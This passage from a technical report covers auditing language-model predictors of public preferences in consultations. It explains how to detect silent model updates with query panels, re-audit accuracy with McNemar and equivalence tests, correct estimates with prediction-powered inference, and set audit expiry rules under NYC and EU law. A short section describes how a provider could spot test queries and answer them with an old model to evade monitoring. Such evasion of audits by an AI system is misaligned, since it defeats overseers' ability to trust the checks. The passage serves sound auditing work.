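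Several endpoints passed the test when the prompts asked the model to continue a Wikipedia paragraph but failed when the prompts contained programming tasks or general instructions. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to companies that resell access to models, therefore warns that a pass covers only the samples tested and does not certify that a company serves the right model. For a consultation, the obvious choice is to test with the prompts the predictor uses.

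### A fixed panel of real queries

An auditor can select a panel of discriminative queries from the consultation and rerun them unchanged at regular intervals. The auditor compares the new predictions with the predictor's earlier ones, so the panel needs no new answers from people and can run every week without using up the held-out ratings.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes the closest published precedent for such a panel. Miao, Huang and colleagues wanted to check whether companies that resell access to models serve the model a customer requests. They gave each of 16 models five simple prompts, such as a request to pick a number or a colour from a list, and repeated each prompt 50 times. For each prompt, a chi-squared test compares how often each option appeared with its frequency in a stored reference of 1,000 answers. A formula then combines the five p-values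 into one.

The method suits a rating query well, since the answer is one of seven digits. Miao and colleagues also count malformed answers as a separate category, which on a panel would show a rise in refusals that a comparison of valid ratings alone would miss. For the four models whose results they report by number of requests, the test made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048. However, these tests replaced one model with a different one, which is easier to detect than a modest update to the same model.

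Their formula for combining p-values gives most weight to the smallest ones. If four questions have a p-value of 0.5 and the fifth has 0.0001, the combined value is about 0.0005, so one strong signal is enough to trigger an alarm. A shift across a whole group can instead be a small change in every query, with no strong signal in any. A panel therefore also needs a comparison of averages for each group.

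Suppose the average predicted approval of a statement in group B was 4.10, 4.13, 4.08, 4.11 and 4.12 in five runs on different days around the audit, and a later run gives 3.85. A drop of about a quarter of a point might go unnoticed in a single query, but 3.85 is far outside the range of the earlier averages. The repeated runs at the start are essential for detecting this change, and Facchini's comparison of claude-fable-5-1 lacked them.

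A panel of about 200 queries could cover the same groups and kinds of statement as the audit, and include some predictions close to any fixed approval level. If each query contains 1,500 tokens and the auditor sends it five times, one run uses 1.5 million input tokens. At the September 2026 prices listed by Miao and colleagues, this input would cost about $3 with GPT-6 Sol or $0.15 with GPT-6 Luna. The one-digit answers would add very little, but hidden reasoning would cost extra. Every run sends participants' words to the provider again, so their consent should cover repeated use.

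The panel and the generic tests detect different things. None of the studies described here tried these tests on a preference predictor, so the entries below are inferred from how the tests work.

| What changed | "x" or border inputs | Panel of real queries |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights, very slightly | Probably an alarm | An alarm only if ratings move noticeably |
| A filter that now blocks questions about abortion | Probably no alarm | An alarm, because invalid answers increase |
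| Predicted approval in one group | Perhaps an alarm, but no hint about the group | An alarm if the panel has enough queries for that group |
| The text attached to tokens, but not the probabilities | An alarm | No alarm unless the rating digits are among those tokens |
| The handling of long prompts only | No alarm | An alarm if it alters enough answers |

A model's responses to generic prompts often shift even when an update concerns an unrelated subject. When Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model further on 1,000 programming examples, their test usually detected the change in how the model continued Wikipedia paragraphs. The main argument for generic tests is that an auditor doesn't need to guess in advance what an update will affect. A sensible schedule is to run a generic test every hour, and to run the panel every week, whenever a generic test raises an alarm, and immediately before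 and after the live selection.

### Interpreting an alarm or its absence

An alarm from a generic test does not show that predicted approval has moved. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the distance between two sets of answers explained only 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy scores on programming tasks. A panel gives more direct evidence because it shows which predictions moved and by how much. Judging whether the new predictions are better or worse requires people's own answers.

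An alarm doesn't identify its cause. Miao and colleagues changed settings without changing the model, and their test often reported a difference. With small changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter output limit, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed the test at least 69% of the time, but some small changes made the other three models fail frequently. When the prompt asked for a particular answer style or format, DeepSeek's model passed at most 1% of the time. Before blaming the provider, an auditor should use the saved hashes and settings to check that the organisers' own software has not changed.

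Frequent testing also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, an hourly test of a model that never changes would raise about 438 false alarms a year, and a weekly panel would raise two or three. An hourly test therefore needs a much stricter threshold. After an alarm, an auditor should repeat the test before suspending a consultation.

A test that finds no change is weak evidence of stability if it was small or measured the wrong behavior. At their peak, Anthropic's infrastructure faults in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, yet the problem went unnoticed for weeks. At that rate, a fault would have affected two or three of B3IT's 15 requests on average, compared with about 160 calls in a panel of 1,000. The fault would still have had to change the panel's ratings enough to stand out from the noise.

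A provider could also recognise test queries and answer them with an old model or stored log probabilities, which would be easy if a customer sent the letter "x" every hour. Chauvin and colleagues think this would risk the provider's reputation, and none of these studies reports a provider doing it. Real queries are harder to recognise as tests, especially if the auditor sends them through the organisers' account among live traffic. Exact repeats could still reveal the test, so it helps to record a large panel at the start and use a different part of it each time.

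Some APIs don't allow very short outputs. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, though not for those sent directly to its own API. Monitoring can continue if the response still includes the first token's log probabilities, but paying for 16 tokens instead of one raises the annual cost of hourly tracking from $0.14 to about $1.70.

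## Repeating the audit against people's own answers

To find out whether a model's new predictions are closer to what people think, the auditor has to repeat the original test, with the old and new models predicting the same held-out ratings. Even a reliable change alarm can't show this.

### Running both models on the same ratings

The re-audit has five steps.

1. Freeze the prompt, settings and scoring code of the original audit, and write down how large a loss of accuracy would be acceptable.
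2. Have the old and new models predict the same held-out ratings. If the provider has removed the old model, use its saved predictions.
3. Run each model several times to measure how much its predictions vary without any change.
4. Compare the errors for all participants together and for each group.
5. Rerun the selection of statements with each model's predictions and see whether the result changes.

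The prompt has to stay the same because small choices in the set-up can matter as much as the model. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) simulated the same 85 survey participants in 252 ways. The versions differed only in the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the demographic details in the prompt, and whether the questions came together or separately. Agreement with the participants' real answers varied widely, and versions that did well on one measure, such as ranking the participants, often did poorly on another. If organisers rewrite the prompt when they switch models, the auditor can't tell which change caused a difference.

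A frozen prompt may put the new model at a disadvantage, since the organisers wrote it for the old one. They can improve the prompt after the comparison, but they should use other ratings to do so and then audit the result as a new predictor.

Saved predictions work as well as live ones for comparing the two models, because both sets of predictions are for the same ratings. But a single saved run does not show how much the old model's predictions varied between runs, so organisers should save several runs while that model is still available.

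### How much an unchanged predictor varies

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran an unchanged Llama 3.1 8B twice on 25,282 benchmark questions. Between the runs, 1.3% of the answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Changing only the hardware or the serving software raised this share to between 2.4% and 2.8%. Overall accuracy changed by at most 0.14 percentage points, because flips in the two directions nearly cancelled out.

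Answers to opinion and personality questions can be much less stable. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models answered three questionnaire items twice with identical prompts, and only 70.5% of the valid pairs matched. The models' average answers were steadier, correlating at 0.915 between the two appearances of 35 items that were in more than one questionnaire. An auditor should therefore average several runs of each query. Five runs of 500 queries still count as 500 ratings, not 2,500, because the extra runs add no human answers.

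Repeated runs of the same prompt are necessary even at a temperature of 0, but they do not show whether rewording the prompt would change the predictions. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats consistency across prompt wordings as a separate kind of reliability.

A new model's runs can agree more closely without the model being more accurate. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, most types of simulated person built on Google's Gemma changed sides between two answers less often than real people did. With Alibaba's Qwen, the researchers could make ordinary simulated people about as consistent as real people, but the correlations between the simulated people's answers then became less realistic.

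People's own inconsistency limits how accurate any predictor can be. In the same study, a person's first answer predicted the side of the scale they chose ten days later only about 92% of the time. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cite an experiment that scored simulations of 1,052 Americans against how consistently each person repeated their own answers. An auditor can set a similar benchmark by asking some participants the same questions twice.

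### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

In an invented example, 100 people each rated five statements. A prediction counts as right if it falls on the same side of the approval level as the person's real rating. The old model predicts 425 of the 500 ratings right (85%) and the new one 410 (82%).

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 385 | 40 |
| Old model wrong | 25 | 50 |

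McNemar's test uses only the 65 ratings on which one model was right and the other wrong. If the models were equally accurate, each of these would be as likely to favour the old model as the new one. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

(40 − 25)² / (40 + 25) = 3.46.

This gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

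Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided exact test for losses, which would give a p-value of 0.04 here. A two-sided exact test would give 0.08. The auditor has to choose between them in advance, because someone who chose afterwards could report either a significant loss or no significant loss.

Even a p-value well above 0.05 would not show that the new model is as good as the old one. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes the same point: "Detection is not certification". If the audit had covered only 100 ratings, with eight new errors and five corrections, the loss would still be 3 points, but McNemar's p-value would be about 0.4. If a non-significant result counted as a pass, organisers could make a pass more likely by collecting fewer ratings.

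An equivalence test assumes that the new model differs from the old one until the data show otherwise. The auditor states a margin in advance, say 5 percentage points, and the new model passes only if the data rule out a difference that large or larger. The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss of 5 points or more and one to rule out a gain of that size. If each test uses a 5% significance threshold, the new model passes when the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5 points.

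In the example, 13% of the ratings flipped and the loss is 3%, so the standard error of the loss is

√(0.13 − 0.03²) / √500 = 0.016, or 1.6 points.

The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of 3 points, from about 0.4 to 5.6. Its upper end exceeds 5, so the new model fails the test. The failure does not prove that the true loss is more than 5 points, only that the audit can't exclude it. (The interval leaves out zero although the p-value is 0.06 because a 90% interval corresponds to a threshold of 0.10, not 0.05.)

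Organisers who would welcome an improvement of any size can drop the test against large gains. The new model would still fail, because the possible loss exceeds the margin.

With a large sample, a difference can be statistically significant yet small enough to pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models' scores on Korean and English versions of the same puzzles. McNemar's test found a difference for four models, but none exceeded 4.8 points and all four passed an equivalence test with a 10-point margin. With about 20,000 questions, Kübler and colleagues detected a loss of 0.3 points. Statistical significance alone is therefore not enough to accept or reject a new model.

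### Choosing the margin

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed test set after a change and pausing or rolling back if reliability "degrades materially". The margin sets a numerical threshold for "materially". *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises researchers to set the margin before seeing the data and to base it on a practical requirement instead of a round figure.

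*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points because the differences that mattered in that study were 30 to 48 points. It also reported results for margins of 3 and 7. In the example above, the new model would fail at 3 and 5 points but pass at 7. An auditor who chose 7 after seeing the interval would be fitting the standard to the result. The auditor could instead report that the data rule out a loss of 6 points or more. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls a limit derived from the data this way an exclusion bound and distinguishes it from a declaration of equivalence.

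No single margin suits every consultation, since a loss of 3 points can reverse a close result but leave a clear one unchanged. The organisers can find a suitable margin by altering the original predictions, one group at a time, until the selected statements change. The margin should be well below the smallest alteration that changes the selection. They should also apply a margin to each statement's total predicted approval, which accuracy does not measure.

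### Why five ratings per person widen the interval

The calculations so far treat the 500 ratings as independent, but they come from 100 people. If the new model misreads what one participant wrote, it may get several of that person's ratings wrong at once. The variance of the result then grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the correlation between the changes for the same person. With five ratings and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.4. The 500 ratings are then worth only about 357 independent ones, McNemar's p-value rises above 0.1, and the 90% interval for the loss widens to between −0.1 and 6.1 points.

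The auditor can calculate the interval with a bootstrap, without estimating ρ. Each round draws 100 people at random from the sample, allowing repeats, keeps all five ratings of each person drawn, and recalculates the loss. The interval spans the middle 90% of the results from several thousand rounds.

Scoring predictions only as right or wrong can miss a change, since a prediction that moves from 4.1 to 5.9 may stay on the same side of the approval level. For scores other than right or wrong, Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test, which randomly shuffles the labels "old" and "new" and checks how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. With several ratings per person, the auditor should swap the labels for all of a person's ratings together.

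The table shows how many ratings an auditor needs for an 80% chance of passing if the new model is exactly as accurate as the old one and 13% of the predictions flip, as in the example. The last column uses a correlation of 0.1.

| Margin | Independent ratings | People with five ratings each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 450 | about 125 |
| 3 points | about 1,240 | about 350 |
| 2 points | about 2,780 | about 780 |

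The auditor needs far more ratings if the new model is slightly worse. If the true loss is 3 points and the margin is 5, the auditor needs about 2,000 independent ratings for the same chance of a pass.

Adding more people does not make up for having too few statements. If everyone rates the same five statements, the audit compares the models only on those five, and a model change may affect predictions for new statements quite differently.

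### Comparing groups

The auditor should run the same tests for each group. Suppose 60 of the 100 people in the example are in group A and 40 are in group B, and the flips split as follows.

| | Ratings | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy | McNemar's p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 300 | 10 | 15 | +1.7 points | 0.32 |
| Group B | 200 | 30 | 10 | −10 points | 0.002 |
| Everyone | 500 | 40 | 25 | −3 points | 0.06 |

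The new model is clearly worse for group B, although the overall test found no significant difference. An auditor who tests many groups will find some apparent losses by chance, so the threshold has to be stricter. Kübler and colleagues' method for testing several benchmarks also works for groups. It takes the largest standardised drop across the groups and simulates how often chance alone would produce a drop at least that large in any of them. For these two groups, that probability is about 0.002, so the loss in group B remains significant.

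*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026) recommends defining the groups before the validation, based on the decision at stake, and reporting the worst group's result beside the average. It also warns that a group with 30 human respondents cannot support a strong claim either way. With 15 people and 75 ratings, the 90% interval in the example would extend about 7 points either side of the estimate, even before allowing for several ratings per person. Such a group could not pass a 5-point test even if its measured loss were zero. The auditor then has to recruit more people from that group or report that the predictions for it remain untested.

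### Rerunning the selection

The last step is to run the selection rule on both sets of predictions. Fish and colleagues generate their candidate statements at a temperature of 1, so a complete rerun would produce different ones even if the model had not changed. To isolate the effect on the predictions, the auditor should keep the original candidates and rerun only the discriminative queries and the selection rule. Repeated runs of the old model show how often the slate changes through noise alone.

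If the models select different slates from the same candidates, the organisers can use the held-out ratings to judge which slate is better only if participants rated those candidates. Otherwise, they need a fresh sample of people to rate both slates.

Some published figures about the candidates also depend on the predictor. Fish and colleagues report that participants would prefer a generated statement to another participant's 74.5% of the time, but the discriminative query predicted these preferences. A change in the model could therefore raise the figure even if the statements were no better.

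An unchanged slate is good evidence that the model change did not affect this result. It is weaker evidence that the change will not affect the next consultation, where the leading statements may be closer together.

### Separating a changed model from changed opinions

If the auditor collects new ratings for the re-audit, accuracy can fall because the model changed or because the public's ratings did. To separate the two, the auditor has to test the old and new models on both the old and new ratings. The figures below are invented.

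| | Ratings from 2025 | Ratings from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 85% | 80% |
| New model | 82% | 81% |

The old model's accuracy fell from 85% on the old ratings to 80% on the current ones. Its predictions were the same both times, so the fall must come from changes in people's answers. Comparing only the original audit (85%) with the latest one (81%) would therefore be misleading, because it would make the whole 4-point drop look like an effect of the new model. Within each column the ratings are the same, so any difference comes from the models. The new model is 3 points worse than the old one on the old ratings and 1 point better on the current ones. Each of these differences needs its own interval, and the 1-point gain may well be noise.

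The top row does not require access to the old model if the same people rate the same statements again, because the auditor can score the saved predictions against the new answers. New participants or new statements would require new predictions from the old model, which it cannot make after its shutdown.

All four comparisons should use what participants originally wrote about their views. If the second year's prompts contained newer texts, the auditor would have changed the input as well as the ratings. After these comparisons, a further run with new texts shows how much accuracy the organisers could recover by asking people to explain their views again.

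The old model may predict slightly less well even if opinions haven't changed. When a prompt contains four ratings from the same day as the hidden fifth, all five may reflect the person's mood or way of using the scale that day, which makes the fifth easier to predict. Asking some participants again after about ten days gives a baseline for this effect, because few people will have changed their minds by then.

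### When old ratings are enough

Old ratings are enough to check whether a new model predicts the same people's answers as well as its predecessor did. This check is usually the urgent one when a provider replaces a model mid-consultation. The old ratings are suitable only if they have stayed private and the organisers have not used them to improve the prompt.

New ratings are needed when the topic, the population or the type of statement changes, or when an event such as a court ruling may have changed opinions. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, treat the results of their tests as specific to a family of questions, a model version, a prompt, a population and a time. Of these conditions, a re-audit that uses old ratings updates only the model version.

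A newer model may also have seen published ratings in training. It could then reproduce answers from memory, and the re-audit would overstate how well it predicts. The responses that Fish and colleagues published have this problem. Kutzner and colleagues see only two likely remedies, using unpublished data or using a model whose training ended before the data were published.

Testing directly for memorised answers is difficult. *Plausible but Not Valid* tested whether models could reproduce its questionnaire items word for word. They did so at most 4.7% of the time, and their recall was unrelated to how well they simulated the respondents. But the test covered only the wording of the questions, and a model might have memorised people's answers without being able to reproduce the questionnaire.

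Testing the models on fresh, private ratings as well as the published ones is more informative. Suppose an old model, trained before the ratings were published, does equally well on both sets. If the new model beats it only on the published ratings, memorisation is a plausible explanation, and the auditor can rely on the results from the private ratings alone.

### Correcting the average with a fresh sample

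If organisers need the share of participants who approve of a statement, they can ask a random sample of participants and use the answers to correct the model's predictions, without having to show that a new model is as good as the old one. This method is called prediction-powered inference. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) explains that it follows an older practice in survey sampling of combining a model with a random sample.

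The estimate is the average prediction for everyone plus the average of real minus predicted answers in the sample. Suppose a consultation has 10,000 participants and the model predicts that 56% approve of a statement. The organisers ask 200 randomly chosen participants, and actual approval among them is 5 percentage points higher than the model predicted for them. The corrected estimate is 56 + 5 = 61%.

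The standard error depends on how much the gap varies between people. If the gap's standard deviation is 0.45, the standard error is 0.45/√200 = 0.032, or 3.2 points. With the 200 answers alone, 61% of them approving, it would be √(0.61 × 0.39)/√200, or about 3.4 points. The predictions add as much precision as 35 more human answers would. They add no sampling error of their own because the model has made a prediction for every participant.

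This estimate stays valid after a silent update as long as one version of the model produced all the predictions. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give the reason in one line. If Y is a person's real answer and f the prediction, the expected value of the estimate is

E(f) + E(Y − f) = E(Y).

Any bias in the predictions cancels out of the corrected estimate. If an update raises every prediction by 4 points, the average prediction rises from 56% to 60% and the average gap falls from 5 points to 1, so the corrected estimate is still 61%.

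The cancellation fails if the update arrives between the two parts of the calculation. Suppose the organisers obtain predictions for the 200 sampled people before the update and for everyone else after it. The gap is still 5 points, but the average prediction has risen to almost 60%, so the estimate is almost 65%. A simple safeguard is to make and save one prediction per participant, draw the sample afterwards, and use the saved predictions in both parts. The 200 answers must also stay out of the prompts and any training, or the measured gap will be too small.

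### Why a weak predictor saves little

With this method, a less accurate model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. The next table shows how much precision is lost when the predictor returns only "approves" or "does not approve". In every row, the average gap is 5 points and the sample has 200 people. The middle row matches the example above.

| Predictions that are right | Standard error | Number of human answers with the same precision |
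|---|---|---|
| 85% | 2.7 points | 323 |
| 82% | 3.0 points | 268 |
| 79.5% | 3.2 points | 235 |
| 76% | 3.4 points | 200 |
| 70% | 3.9 points | 160 |

A predictor that is right 76% of the time doesn't make the estimate any more precise, and a less accurate one makes it less precise than the human answers alone. Wei and Zhu show that well-scaled predictions multiply the effective sample size by about 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in people's answers that the model predicts. An R² of 0.1 has the same effect as collecting 11% more answers, and 0.4 the same effect as collecting 67% more.

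The gains in real surveys have been small. Wei and Zhu tested 83 questions from two large American surveys, on health and on social and political opinions. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier answers helped as much, on average, as surveying 7% to 12% more people, but the best language models helped only as much as surveying about 3% more. These models received only demographic and economic facts about each person. A preference predictor that also has people's own words might do better, but none of this work tests one.

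Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, show that the simple correction can perform badly with a weak predictor. They simulated answers to three survey questions in four ways and corrected the averages with 100 human answers. The uncorrected averages were wrong by 35% to 86%, depending on the method. The simple correction reduced these errors to between 7% and 19%, but the corrected estimates varied so much that they were only about as precise as estimates from 57 to 68 human answers alone.

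A refinement avoids this loss by multiplying every prediction by a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. At a weight of 0, only the human answers count. Krsteski and colleagues found average weights of 0.05 to 0.3 for the three questions. The errors fell to between 3% and 5%, and the predictions helped about as much as collecting 1% to 7% more human answers would have. The four language models in this study are small and now old, but Wei and Zhu got no better results with somewhat newer ones.

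For many consultations, the result comes almost entirely from the 200 human answers, and the main benefit of collecting them is that the result no longer depends on the model's accuracy.

### What the correction does not repair

Adding 5 points to an average does not show which individuals the model misjudged or change the order of their predicted ratings. Prediction-powered inference is therefore better suited to a final check on a few leading statements than to building a slate. To find out which of two statements has more support, the organisers should have the same 200 people rate both, so that the correction applies directly to the difference.

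A correction for the whole population can also make the estimate for one group worse. When Krsteski and colleagues applied such a correction to a dietary survey, the error fell in six of seven groups but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% among women. Organisers who need an estimate for a group have to calculate the gap within that group. If 80 of the 200 people belong to group B and the gap varies as much as before, the standard error for group B is 5 points.

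The sample is random only if the people who answer resemble those who do not. If supporters of a statement reply more readily, the measured gap is too large and the correction carries that error into the result. Tigre and Souto tested a related method that adjusts for differences in who responds. The method needs a list of everyone invited, a record of who replied, and enough information about both groups to explain the difference. In simulations where whether people replied depended on the answers they would have given, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value at most 0.2% of the time.

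## When an audit should expire and what should trigger a new one

A re-audit measures how well one version of a model predicted certain people's answers at a certain time. The organisers still need a rule for how long to rely on the audit. They should write it down before the consultation begins, because later everyone involved may know which version of the model gives the result they prefer.

### A date, an event or a fresh check

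The simplest rule is a fixed expiry date, for example a year after the audit. Anyone can check whether the organisers have kept to it, and it requires a new audit even if nobody has noticed a change. It also limits how out of date people's answers can become. But the date doesn't depend on when the provider changes the model. A one-year rule would have kept a September 2026 audit of gemini-3.7-flash valid for about eleven months after Google redirected that name to a newer model.

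Alternatively, the audit can lapse when a listed event occurs, such as a redirect or a repeated alarm from the panel of real queries. The organisers then pay for a new audit only when they have a reason to. The rule fails if nobody notices the event. A user could not have detected the five-week shift in claude-fable-5-1 from the changelog or the returned model name. Public opinion can also change without any event on the provider's side.

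A check before each consequential use tests the version that is about to make the predictions. If organisers have to repeat it every time, they will probably keep it small, and a small check finds only large errors. A check before use would also miss a safety filter that the provider installs two days later, while the live queries are still running. A second check after the run would detect that filter, but not a fault that appeared and disappeared between the two checks.

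These rules fail in different circumstances, so combining them makes sense. The audit then lapses on its expiry date, after a listed event or after a failed check, whichever comes first.

### New York City's one-year limit

The laws described here are useful as worked examples of expiry rules, although they were not written for preference predictors and none clearly covers one used in an ordinary consultation.

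The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) allows employers to use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, or scores them above the median. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the year runs from the date of the audit. It adds that the law requires no particular action in response to the results, although discrimination law still applies.

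New York City's rules, which the legislation archive AGORA reproduces in *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, include the example of an employment agency that has used a tool for six months, relying on an audit that is ten months old. The agency needs a new audit in two months, because the one-year limit includes the time between the audit and the tool's first use. If a consultation followed the same rule, one that was audited in January and started in May could run for only eight months before it needed a new audit.

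In another example in the rules, an employer with three years of its own data, enough for a statistically significant audit, may no longer rely on an audit that uses test data. The equivalent for a consultation would be to accept public ratings for a first audit but require the participants' own ratings later.

Neither the law nor the rules include a change of model as a reason for an earlier audit. The employer has to publish the date it began using the tool, but not the version of any language model in it. A tool with a new model might count as a different tool and need its own audit, but the rules do not define when a change makes a tool different. The duty also falls on the employer, not the vendor, so an employer could rely on an eleven-month-old audit without knowing that the vendor had since switched models.

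This law does not cover a preference predictor, even if a New York employer uses it to consult its own staff, because predicting support for a statement does not screen anyone for a job. The law could apply if the employer used the predictions to decide whom to promote.

### The EU AI Act and planned changes

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification rather than on a set date. A substantial modification is a change to a system already on the market or in use that the original assessment did not foresee, and that either affects the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose.

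People could disagree about how this definition applies to hosted models, since a new safety filter might affect compliance in one system but not in another. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the European Commission has published an indicative threshold based on computing power, but it mainly concerns further training, not changes to filters or routing. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification, according to the think tank CERRE's report *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

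Article 72 of the Act, the European Union's *Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan for high-risk AI systems* (2024), also requires a company that offers a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. If the system runs on another company's language model, the company offering it has to monitor a model it doesn't control. Facchini finds no notice period in the Act for changes to the underlying model.

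The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, as the trade association Leaseurope (2026) explains.

The law firm Arthur Cox lists the administration of justice and democratic practices among the areas in which stand-alone systems can be high-risk. In the 2024 text of the AI Act, the democratic part covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. A predictor that helps a city choose statements for a report probably falls outside it. Organisers should take legal advice if the selected statements will go to a referendum or if the system will advise people how to vote. A trial by researchers may be exempt, because the amended Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's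 *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service.

Medical regulation offers a more practical way to handle frequent updates. In the United States, the manufacturer of an AI medical device can submit a plan with the device that states what it intends to change and how it will test each change. Once the regulator authorises the plan, changes within it need no new application. The rules apply only to medical devices and are written for manufacturers who decide when their devices change. Organisers who use a hosted model can't decide when it changes, but they can still agree in advance which tests each kind of change requires and what result counts as a pass.

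### Triggers proposed for language models

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace vague terms such as "material change" with triggers that providers would have to act on. They don't set the thresholds. The last column of the table adapts each trigger to a consultation.

| Trigger | Duty that Abraham and Bucknall propose | Possible rule for a consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: scores on a benchmark or refusals on safety tests shift past a threshold, or a dangerous ability appears | Full re-evaluation | Repeat the audit against held-out ratings whenever the provider replaces the model |
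| Drift: answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift past a threshold | Updated documentation | Rerun the original audit's queries and the selection, and repeat the audit if the predictions have moved by more than the margin |
| Component: the provider changes a system prompt, filter, router, search component, tool, computing budget or tokenizer | A logged disclosure within a fixed time | Run the panel of real queries before the next selection |

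The proposed duties suit a regulator concerned with dangerous abilities, but they would be too weak for a consultation. A model can become worse at predicting one group's approval without gaining or losing any general ability. Under the proposal, a provider that noticed this drift would only have to update its documentation, and a provider that added a filter blocking questions about abortion would only have to log it. For a consultation, the response should depend on how much the predictions change, regardless of what kind of change to the model caused it.

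Providers would also know the reference tests and could keep their models stable on those while other behaviour changed. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this risk and suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders access to secret ones, though they do not expect either measure to remove the problem.

Facchini recommends that organisations using the models run a new audit after a retirement notice, the announcement of a redirect or a change in the system fingerprint. For a preference predictor, these events call for different responses. A retirement notice doesn't invalidate the current audit, but it sets the latest date on which the audit can expire and gives the organisers time to test a successor while the old model still runs. OpenAI's notice for GPT-4.1 left three months for this testing. A redirect ends the audit when it takes effect. A changed fingerprint is weaker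 evidence of a change, so running the panel is a reasonable first response.

Organisers should add their own changes to the list of triggers for a new audit. A new prompt, scoring rule or topic can invalidate an audit even if the provider has changed nothing.

### Auditing a whole class of models

Facchini also proposes testing a property across all of a provider's successive models, so that the evidence still applies after the provider replaces a model. This works only if the models share the property. Facchini's example is the premium for founders from elite universities, which was positive in every run of the original pitch.

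The size of the elite premium was much less consistent. Three of the five newer models tested a year later exceeded the largest premium of September 2025 (d = 0.47), so an auditor who had treated that value as the upper limit for the class would have been wrong. The premium for female founders was also positive in all 16 runs, but ranged from 0.07 to 0.54. When Facchini combined six models and six pitches, 98.4% of the variation in the elite premium reflected real differences between the combinations rather than sampling noise.

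In a close consultation, the size of a bias can decide the result. In the invented example with 60 people in group A and 40 in group B, suppose their real answers give statement X 56 approvals and statement Y 58. Two models overstate group B's approval of X. The first overstates it by 2.5 percentage points, or one person in 40, so X gets 57 approvals and Y still wins. The second overstates it by 15 points, or six people, so X gets 62 and wins. A class audit that reported only the direction of the bias would correctly show that both models favour X, but not that the second selects the wrong statement.

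Knowing the direction of a bias still helps in some cases. If every tested model favours X and Y wins anyway, the bias can't be why Y won. If X wins, the organisers need to know how large the bias is in the version they used.

The direction of the errors may not persist either. Some of the gender-gap errors that Neumann and colleagues measured reversed after an update, and Facchini's premium for French names seemed to vanish. An auditor has to test several models to find out whether a predictor's errors will keep their direction, as the elite premium did, or change as they did in these cases.

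A class audit is probably most useful for preparing to replace a model. The same held-out ratings work for every model, so organisers can test two or three possible successors alongside the current one without collecting more human answers. Five runs of 500 queries, at 1,500 input tokens per query, would cost about $7.50 at GPT-6 Sol's September 2026 price. If the provider then announces a shutdown, the organisers will already know which successors did well, although they will still have to check the chosen one just before using it.

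### How likely a model is to stay unchanged

The tracking of 189 endpoints in 2025 gives a rough basis for choosing an interval. If changes occur independently at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance of no change in t years is

e^(−λt).

At the overall rate of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, the chance that an endpoint has none in twelve months is e^(−0.86), or 42%. The table repeats this calculation for other periods and two other rates. The highest rate, 2.2, is for the host Fireworks. The lowest, 0.43, is a cautious upper limit for OpenAI rather than an estimate, because at that rate there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no changes in 6.9 years of tracking.

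| Changes per year | No change in 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 96% | 90% | 81% | 65% |
| 0.86 | 93% | 81% | 65% | 42% |
| 2.2 | 83% | 58% | 33% | 11% |

At the overall rate of change, a model audited yearly would differ from its audited version about a third of the time on average. Auditing every three months would reduce this to a tenth.

Organisers can also set the interval by the risk they are willing to accept. For a 10% chance of at least one change, the interval is −ln(0.9)/λ years. That is about 45 days at the overall rate, 17 days at the Fireworks rate and 89 days at the upper limit for OpenAI.

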